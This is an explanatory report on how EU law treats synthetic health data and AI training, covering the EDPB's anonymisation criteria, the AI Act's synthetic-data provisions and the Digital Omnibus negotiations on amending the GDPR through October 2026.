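Vendors can also leak data through their own privacy checks. Ganev and De Cristofaro report that leading companies show customers exact privacy scores for each new synthetic dataset, which the software calculates by comparing the dataset with the real records. Each score reveals a little about those records, and one published attack uses the scores to reconstruct them.

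Assessing the whole generator makes sense when outsiders can query it or the hospital keeps publishing new tables. That assessment is stricter than necessary if the hospital publishes a single table and deletes the generator or keeps it secure, because an attacker then has only that table. The hospital could treat the generator as personal data and still show that the table is anonymous.

### Conclusions about people in the data

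The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation deal with synthetic data under the No Inference criterion because these data represent correlations in the original records. General patterns do not violate this criterion, so a hospital may use synthetic patients to predict a new patient's illness.

The legal status of synthetic records is different if someone can work out that a particular person was in the original data. The Board gives the example of a supposedly anonymous dataset from which someone can infer that Alex belongs to a rowing club. The same reasoning would apply to synthetic records generated from the data of an HIV clinic's patients.

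An attack can violate the criterion without being perfectly accurate, and success against one person can be enough. But the attacker must have good reason to trust the result. If an attacker infers everyone's salary, gets only one right and cannot tell which, the Board does not consider the criterion violated.

This distinction helps to interpret Lautraite and colleagues' attacks on blended patients. Most of the records they reconstructed from the breast tumour data were real, so an attacker could reasonably trust any one of them. Nearly all those from the HIV trial were wrong, so an attacker who could not identify the right ones would have learned little. In both cases, the attacker would still have to connect a reconstructed record to a person.

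### Leaving one patient out

It is difficult to trace how a complex generator leads to a conclusion about a patient, so a hospital will usually need the EDPB's alternative, which is to generate the synthetic data again without her data. The hospital generates one version from the original records (D in the draft's notation) and another from the same records without any data relating to her (D′). If the conclusion follows in the same way from both versions, it does not depend on her data.

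In the clinic's data, three of the four patients under 50 had asthma, and one of the four older patients had porphyria. Removing one record changes how often the diagnosis appears among artificial patients of that age:

| Record removed | Conclusion | Probability with the record | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older patient with porphyria | A patient aged 50 or over has porphyria | 25% | 0% |
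| Younger patient with asthma | A patient under 50 has asthma | 75% | 67% |

The conclusion about porphyria depends entirely on one woman's record. A neighbour who knows that she is over 50 and spent two months in the hospital would learn her diagnosis from a synthetic row with porphyria and a stay of 60 nights. Removing the younger patient's record would only slightly weaken the conclusion about asthma. If 3,000 of a clinic's 4,000 patients under 50 had asthma, removing one of those 3,000 would lower the share with asthma only from 75% to 74.99%.

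The EDPB does not say how large a difference may be before a conclusion no longer follows "in the same way", so a hospital has no figure to apply. In another footnote, it refers to a significant change in someone's beliefs that could affect an action. A fall from 75% to 67% would probably not change how anyone treated the patient.

The hospital also needs to repeat the comparison, because the generator's output is random. If it made only one table from the full data and one from the data without the porphyria patient's record, there would be a 34% chance that neither mentioned the disease, and the hospital would wrongly conclude that her record made no difference. With five tables made from the full data, the chance of missing the disease falls to about 0.5%.

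### How close this comes to differential privacy

Differential privacy rests on the same comparison of D with D′. When the privacy budget, ε, is small, an attacker is almost as likely to reach a given conclusion about a patient without her record as with it. A generator with a small ε should therefore pass the EDPB's comparison for every patient, but a large ε gives no such assurance. Passing the comparison does not establish differential privacy, which must hold for every conclusion about every patient in any dataset the hospital might have had. The comparison covers only one conclusion about one patient in the actual data. To repeat it for each of 100,000 patients, a hospital would have to fit its generator another 100,000 times, leaving out a different patient each time. It could limit the check to the most unusual patients, but Stadler and colleagues found that which patients are most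 exposed cannot be predicted from a generator's design.

The comparison can also fail when patients resemble each other, as with the two women with diabetes in the six-row table. If the clinic had treated two sisters with porphyria, removing only one sister's record would not keep the word "porphyria" out of the synthetic table. The EDPB's footnote requires removing all data relating to the person, and one sister's inherited disease arguably relates to the other, so the clinic should remove both records. Differential privacy covers this case directly, because the limit for two people together is 2ε.

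The EDPB's comparison has a practical advantage: a hospital can apply it to an existing generator without adding noise.

### "Anonymous enough"

Vallevik, Befring and colleagues (2025), in *Processing of synthetic data in AI development for healthcare*, combined a legal analysis with an experiment in which they generated synthetic data and simulated attacks on them. They concluded that synthetic data are likely to be anonymous, depending on certain factors, but that the law is unclear about what risk counts as reasonably likely. The article appeared in a law journal in 2026 as part of SYNTHIA, a European research project on synthetic health data.

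In SYNTHIA's interview *Navigating the Grey Zone*, Vallevik and a colleague at DNV, an assurance and risk management company, say they assess what additional information an attacker could obtain, how much the attacker would gain from identifying someone, and how much time, money and expertise this would take. They think synthetic data only have to be "anonymous enough", and they want regulators to set clearer thresholds so that hospitals are less hesitant to share data.

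The GDPR does not require zero risk. The information an attacker could obtain is central to the EDPB's test, while motive and computing power offer a hospital less reassurance. The EDPB warns against assuming that nobody would want to identify a patient, and it considers most known attacks feasible on ordinary computers. In its view, the main obstacle is often finding the additional information needed, especially if it is scattered across several places. A hospital that relies on this obstacle should leave a margin for error, because a later leak could give an attacker the missing information.

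Ganev and De Cristofaro argue more strictly that synthetic data should not count as anonymous without an additional privacy mechanism. They match each risk that regulators want reduced to a type of attack. Membership inference, for example, tests whether someone can link a person to the training data. They acknowledge that these attacks do not capture every risk and set no success rate above which data stop being anonymous.

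Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how much an attacker knows. The law requires a hospital to consider the attackers who could realistically reach its data, which supports the SYNTHIA researchers' case-by-case approach. Their general claim that synthetic data are very often anonymous is harder to accept for records that anyone can download, because the hospital cannot know what other information a future user will have.

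### Who has to prove it

Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers must support privacy claims with evidence, and that making data synthetic is not evidence of privacy. They screened papers from three leading AI conferences in 2024 and 2025. At one conference, only a small minority of the 2025 papers that used synthetic data both mentioned privacy and included a formal guarantee or a simulated attack. At another, nearly every paper mentioned privacy because ethics statements were compulsory. The screening was automatic and did not assess whether any dataset was unsafe.

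A comparison of seven commercial tools found that some vendors mentioned differential privacy without providing a guarantee, and one pointed to security certificates. Such a certificate may show that the company handles its customers' real data carefully, but it does not show what an attacker could learn from the synthetic records. A hospital buying such a tool should ask which attacks the vendor tried, what the attackers knew, and how well the attacks worked against the most exposed patients.

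British regulators and legal commentators presume that synthetic data made from patients' records are personal data unless the risk of identification is shown to be remote, according to DARE UK's *Are synthetic health data personal data*, a summary of work by the PHG Foundation. This presumption fits the GDPR, which requires controllers to demonstrate compliance.

### The case for the opposite default

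The PHG Foundation's report, hosted by the Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD (2023)), also supplies arguments for presuming that synthetic records are not personal data. It describes the practical problems that arise if they are. People have a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, but an artificial patient's diagnosis is neither accurate nor inaccurate about anyone in particular. It is also unclear whom a hospital would have to inform about the artificial records, or what it would have to do if someone objected after their record had been used to fit the generator. Resolving these questions costs money and may delay researchers' access to the data or raise its price.

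Some legislatures already classify synthetic data by type. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 Utah statute as an example of American laws that treat synthetic data as non-personal if they lack direct identifiers, without requiring a test of what an attacker could infer. Such laws give developers certainty, but they would also treat the clinic's table as non-personal, because its row about porphyria contains no name.

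The practical problems are real, but they do not justify presuming that all synthetic data are non-personal. Article 11 of the GDPR already removes some of the burden that the PHG Foundation describes, because a controller that cannot tell which data concern a person generally does not have to collect more information in order to correct or erase those data. The presumption would harm the most exposed patients, since they cannot test the generator and may never learn that the hospital used their records.

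A narrower presumption would be easier to defend. Regulators could presume that records built only from broad published statistics are non-personal, and perhaps records from a properly checked generator with a small ε. Other developers would still have to provide evidence that their records are non-personal. GA4GH's *When are synthetic health data personal data*, a brief from an international alliance for sharing genomic data, predicts that general legal uncertainty will last for some time.

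### Guidance in three countries and a British release

The UK applies its ordinary test for anonymous data to synthetic records. The Information Commissioner's Office requires the risk of identification to be "sufficiently remote" and suggests considering whether a competent, motivated intruder with access to appropriate resources could identify someone. This test is flexible but gives hospitals no procedure specific to synthetic data.

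*Synthetic Data and Health Privacy* (2025) reports that Singapore's data protection commission published a proposed guide on 15 July 2024. The guide covers understanding and preparing the original data, generating the synthetic version, and assessing and managing the remaining risk of re-identification. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission followed with its own guide in December 2024. It also expects developers to test whether their data are safe and useful, and adds a review by a committee. This review could catch a vendor that chose only tests that made its data look good, though the committee would need members who understand re-identification attacks.

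The CPRD, a British government service that supplies researchers with coded records from GP practices, has used such records to make synthetic datasets. These include detailed ones on cardiovascular disease and Covid-19 for developing and testing software. Users need a licence to obtain them. The expert group convened by the MHRA, the regulator that runs the CPRD, recommends a similar combination of synthetic data and controlled access for medical devices. Under the EDPB's draft, the CPRD would still have to consider what its licensees could find out. The PHG Foundation's *Are synthetic health data ‘personal data’* links to a 2024 paper on the privacy of such detailed synthetic records.

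### When the AI Act puts synthetic data first

Two provisions of the EU's AI Act require a developer to show that synthetic data would not be good enough before using real personal data.

To check whether a fracture detector misses more breaks in one ethnic group, a developer needs to know patients' ethnicity, which, like health data, is special category data. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2025) treats this as a clash between non-discrimination and data protection law. The AI Act originally addressed it in Article 10(5), which let providers of high-risk AI systems use such data to detect and correct bias under strict conditions.

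The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced Article 10(5) with Article 4a, which also covers providers of other AI systems and models, and organisations that use AI systems built by others. Processing sensitive data to correct bias must be strictly necessary, and the developer must be unable to correct the bias effectively with other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data". The developer must keep the sensitive data from other parties, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why other data would not be enough.

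In January 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor recommended clearly limiting the extension's scope and requiring strict necessity, the National Law Review reports. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026) describes critics' fear that a narrow exception would become routine. Supporters replied that bias also occurs in systems that are not high-risk, and that the organisations using a system are often the first to see the bias. The final text extends the exception but keeps the strict necessity requirement for everyone.

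Developers often have a good argument that synthetic data are insufficient for detecting bias. The task requires accurate figures for each group, and Kuo and colleagues found that even good synthetic data can fail to provide them. A developer that tested the fracture detector on synthetic X-rays might measure the generator's mistakes instead of the detector's.

A generator can produce realistic records for patients from different ethnic groups only if it has been trained on data that include ethnicity, so someone still needs permission to use the kind of sensitive data that synthetic records are meant to replace. The requirement to try synthetic data first therefore helps most when another organisation has already lawfully made a suitable dataset. A developer that would have to build its own generator could argue that doing so would involve at least as much sensitive data as testing the detector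 directly.

Article 4a has been in force since 27 July 2026, so developers can use it well before the main duties for high-risk systems begin. Those duties start in December 2027 for some uses and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The other provision concerns regulatory sandboxes, in which developers build and test AI under an authority's supervision. According to the European Commission's *Article 59* page, a developer in a sandbox may reuse personal data collected for another purpose if its system serves a substantial public interest, such as detecting disease. The developer must also need the data to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and be unable to meet them with "anonymised, synthetic or other non-personal data". The Commission's *Recital 140* page links this permission to the GDPR's rules on compatible purposes and on health data.

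Read literally, the phrase "other non-personal data" implies that all synthetic data are non-personal, but it does not change the GDPR's definition of personal data. *Synthetic Data and Health Privacy* objects that the Act groups synthetic data with anonymised data without setting any privacy standard. However, the phrase only lists alternatives that a developer must consider, and it would be odd if a rule about sandboxes made a dataset that leaks personal information anonymous everywhere else.

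The sandbox rule gives developers a reason to test whether their synthetic data are anonymous. Personal data created in a sandbox may not be shared outside it, so a developer that used hospital records there to generate synthetic ones could release the synthetic records only if they were anonymous. The same would apply to a fracture detector trained in the sandbox. Member states must have a sandbox operating by 2 August 2027.

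## The Digital Omnibus: rewriting the GDPR for AI training

The EU may change the GDPR before its courts settle the disputes over AI training. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. Four of its changes to the GDPR would affect training: an article on legitimate interest, an exception for sensitive data left in training sets, a narrower definition of personal data and a broader definition of scientific research. The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, dropped the article on legitimate interest in April 2026 and restored it in October. The European Parliament has not yet taken a position, so none of the four changes is law. Only the package's amendments to the AI Act are in force.

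### Article 88c: legitimate interest for AI

The Commission's proposed Article 88c would confirm that organisations may rely on legitimate interest when they develop and operate AI. Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* says this covers training, testing and validation. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* explains that the article would help with only the first of the three steps in the existing legitimate interest test. A developer would no longer have to argue that building an AI system is a legitimate interest, but would still have to satisfy the necessity and balancing steps.

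This would save a web-scale developer little effort, since the Cologne court readily accepted Meta's interest and devoted most of its reasoning to the other two steps. In return, the developer would have to limit the data it selects, inform people better and give them an unconditional right to object, without the personal reasons that Article 21 now requires (Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*). ZTFR doubts that the new right would help once a model is trained, but the right would help anyone who objected before training.

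A private hospital would gain as little as the web developer, and a public hospital would gain nothing for its public tasks because legitimate interest does not cover them.

### Article 9(2)(k): health data left in training sets

The Commission's second clause, Article 9(2)(k), responds to the dispute between the courts in Cologne and Schleswig over posts about other people's illnesses. It would create an exception for special category data in AI. Developers would have to take measures to avoid collecting such data and remove any they found anyway. If removal took disproportionate effort, they could leave the data in place but would have to keep them out of the system's outputs and away from third parties.

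This is the most valuable of the four changes for a web-scale developer. Meta could train on the brother's post about his sister's stay in hospital without waiting for a court to decide whether the ban applies even before she complains. But developers would have to remove only the data they find, so a developer that searches less would have less to remove. How well the clause protects the sister would therefore depend on how thoroughly regulators required developers to search.

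The clause would also better suit companies that run their models as online services, because they can filter the outputs. Companies that publish a model's parameters don't have that control, so they would probably have to remove any memorised health data before release.

The clause would not help a hospital build a fracture detector, because the hospital deliberately collects the X-rays for training. The hospital would still need explicit consent or a suitable research or public health law. It might benefit from the clause if it trained a program to sort staff emails, a few of which happened to mention patients.

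### A narrower definition of personal data

Under the Commission's new definition, information would not be personal data for a holder who has no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if someone else does. Legance (2026), an Italian law firm, points out that the same dataset could then be personal data for one organisation and not for another. The Court of Justice had already accepted this in *EDPS v SRB*, but the Commission's text went further by adding that information would not become personal data for a holder merely because a later recipient might be able to identify the person.

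Suppose a hospital sends coded records to an analytics company that cannot identify the patients, and the analytics company passes them to a phone company that can match them to its customers' movements. Under the EDPB's reading of the judgment, if the analytics company is likely to pass the records on, they are personal data for it too. Under the Commission's text they might not be, in which case the analytics company could hand them over without a legal basis. The GDPR would bind the phone company, but the analytics company could no longer be held responsible for supplying the records.

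The hospital's legal position would not change, because it holds the key to the codes. It would benefit mainly because more AI companies could take its coded records without having to comply with the GDPR. IQVIA would probably still have lost in France, because it could have matched Facebook posts to its records as easily as the regulator did. A developer training on web-scale data would benefit less than a buyer of coded records, because public posts often contain names.

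The Commission also proposed a new Article 41a that would have let it set criteria for when coded data stop being personal data for a given holder. Hospitals and developers would then have had binding rules instead of the EDPB's guidelines.

### A wider definition of scientific research

The Commission proposed to define scientific research in the articles of the GDPR, rather than leave it to a recital as the current text does. Research would include technological development and could serve a commercial interest. It would have to add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways, aim to contribute to society's knowledge and wellbeing, and follow the ethical standards of its field. The definition does not mention independent researchers or verifiable results, as the EDPB's six factors do, so a company that trains a fracture detector for sale could meet it more easily than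 those factors.

If a hospital's reuse of its archive qualified as research, the hospital would not have to apply the compatibility test, as is largely the case now. The Commission also proposed to excuse researchers from notifying each patient individually where this would take disproportionate effort, even if they had collected the data directly from the patients. This would help a hospital that has outdated addresses for thousands of patients.

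A developer training on web-scale data could argue that a new language model applies existing knowledge in new ways, but it would have more trouble showing that its main aim was to add to society's knowledge. Either way, it would need a legal basis.

### How the Council's text changed in 2026

In a joint opinion published in February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed the new definition of personal data, which they thought contradicted established case law. They also saw no need for an article on legitimate interest, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. If the legislature kept the article, they wanted it to be clearer about the balancing assessment and the right to object, and to require more transparency.

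The Council's first draft, also in February, deleted the new definition and Article 41a. Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR* judged that removing these two main amendments effectively ended the reform. The draft also dropped the definition of scientific research, a change that EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. If that definition stays out, companies seeking research status will have to argue for it under recital 159 and the EDPB's factors.

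In March, Latvia objected that a special rule for one technology would undermine the GDPR's technological neutrality (Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026)), and Bulgaria and Estonia later made the same objection. The GDPR regulates what an organisation does with data, whatever tools it uses. The AI exception would let a company keep stray health data from posts in a language model's training set, but it would not cover a historian who compiled an archive of the same posts.

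The second draft, dated 15 April, deleted Article 88c entirely, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. That headline overstated the effect. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* observed that deleting the article would have left existing law unchanged, and Meta was already training AI under that law on the basis of legitimate interest.

A draft of 21 May soon reopened the question, with new language suggesting that AI could rely on legitimate interest, according to Tar and Newman's *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* (2026). The Council had been expected to agree its position at the end of June, but it took the item off the agenda after eight governments, led by Germany, asked for more time (AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026)).

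Ireland took over the Council presidency from Cyprus in July and moved legitimate interest back into a separate article, now numbered 88bis. In *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), the education unions' federation ETUCE urged governments to reject the article. According to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026), Spain wanted companies to continue justifying any use of real data and to anonymise the data they used. Germany held up the vote again by proposing to exempt some companies, non-profit organisations and individuals from the GDPR altogether, which observers considered unrealistic.

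### The mandate of 21 October

The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, describes its main provisions on AI and coded data, which differ from the Commission's proposal in several ways:

| Subject | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest for AI | Article 88c confirms it; necessity and balancing tests remain | Article 88bis confirms it; the same tests remain |
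| Right to object | Unconditional | The existing right in Article 21, for all AI processing, whatever its legal basis |
| Special category data in training sets | Avoid collecting them; remove any found, or keep them out of outputs and away from third parties | Only incidental, residual data; delete any found or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of outputs and away from third parties |
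| Coded data | New definition of personal data | Definition unchanged; new Article 25a on pseudonymised data |

The Council weakened the right to object in the most important case, training based on legitimate interest, where people would again need personal reasons to object. Meta's 2025 opt-out was more generous. noyb complains that the article's references to Article 21 and to the controller's general duties add nothing, because both already apply. This is true of training based on legitimate interest. If the right to object covers every legal basis, it would be a new right for processing based on a contract, for example, but few developers train models on that basis.

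The limit to incidental data should prevent developers from using the exception to gather health data on purpose. A developer that scraped a public forum for people with multiple sclerosis could hardly call the health data it collected incidental. The limit would be harder to apply to a general web crawl that included the same forum among millions of pages.

Article 25a restores part of what the Council had removed from the definition. Coded data would not be personal data for a third party that cannot identify the people in them. If that party passed the data to someone who can, it would be processing personal data. This closes the gap that the Commission's text would have left when the analytics company supplied the phone company. A contractor working on a hospital's instructions would always remain under the GDPR, even if the hospital withheld the key. The EDPB would explain how organisations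 should pseudonymise and anonymise data.

The article would put much of *EDPS v SRB* into the text of the law, but an AI company that buys coded hospital records would still have to show that it cannot identify the patients.

### "Digital expropriation" or the law as it stands

noyb reads Article 88bis as an automatic assumption that an AI company's interest outweighs everyone else's. On this reading, a company could use data people entered decades ago, including data about people who were never its customers, for any project with an AI component. Max Schrems says the profits of AI companies would "typically trump" the right to privacy.

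The mandate does not go that far, because Article 88bis refers to the existing legal basis, which includes the balancing test. A court could still find that Meta's interest does not justify training on a holiday photograph from 2010. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* argues more carefully that a special rule for AI risks creating a presumption that large-scale reuse is acceptable. Meta could argue, for example, that the legislature knew developers train on old posts and approved of it. The concern is realistic, since the Cologne judges had already drawn on the AI Act in a similar way. Parliament could address it by stating in the article that it does not affect the outcome of the balancing test.

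Others think the article would change very little. ZTFR writes that it "clarifies, but it does not transform", and the data protection authorities called it unnecessary. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, argues in *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) that clarification is still valuable because legal uncertainty has held back European AI development. It welcomes confirmation that consent is not the only basis for large-scale training, but warns that other parts of the package could bring uncertainty back.

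CERRE's argument is weaker than it looks for Article 88c or 88bis, because the EDPB had already accepted legitimate interest as a possible basis in 2024 and the article does not change the two tests whose outcome developers find uncertain. The argument is stronger for the exception in Article 9. Without that exception, web-scale developers depend on a rule that the Court of Justice made for search engines. A narrow exception with duties attached would be a more honest solution, provided that the duty to search for sensitive data is strict enough.

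### Whether it does too little

Industry groups and some governments complain that the reform changes too little. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's European association, called even the Commission's original version "largely an administrative clean-up" in *Digital omnibus* (2026). In June, Denmark told the other governments that the accumulated changes left "not much simplification", and gave AI as its example (Council of the EU, *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text*, 2026). The text lacked Article 88c at the time. The October mandate includes it, which addresses part of this complaint.

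Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticised the June text for moving much of the reform into recitals and EDPB guidance, which do not bind courts as the articles do. Article 25a now contains one rule on coded data, but developers will still depend on the EDPB for the details. The law firm Noerr would have preferred the Commission's definition, which it considers right in principle (*Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*).

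Critics also disagree about who would profit. Aura Salla, a centre-right member of the European Parliament, believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. noyb expects American companies to benefit more, because most European companies lack their data and capital. noyb's argument is reasonable for web-scale training, because Meta and Google already hold decades of posts and messages. It is weaker for medical AI, because European hospitals hold the records, but the AI articles would change little in that field.

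### Parliament's turn

Salla and Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, lead Parliament's work on the package. Their committees published a joint draft report on 25 June that largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Other members responded with more than 1,500 amendments. Kaljurand has said she accepts no compromises on data protection, while Salla wants "a real deregulation agenda", so it is far from certain that the two will agree.

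The Council is also divided. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate, but noyb lists Germany among the supporters of the AI article. The two accounts are compatible because Germany's main objections concerned trade secrets and cookie rules.

In November, after the vote, a study by the European Trade Union Institute concluded that the proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights, according to netzpolitik.org's topic page *Digitaler Omnibus*. Uber drivers have used requests for their own data to defend their rights at work. The Council's mandate would make it easier for companies to refuse requests they consider unfounded or excessive, which could also affect people who ask whether a developer has trained a model on their records.

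Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027. It cannot begin negotiating a final text with the Council and the Commission until it has done so, and any of these provisions may still change.
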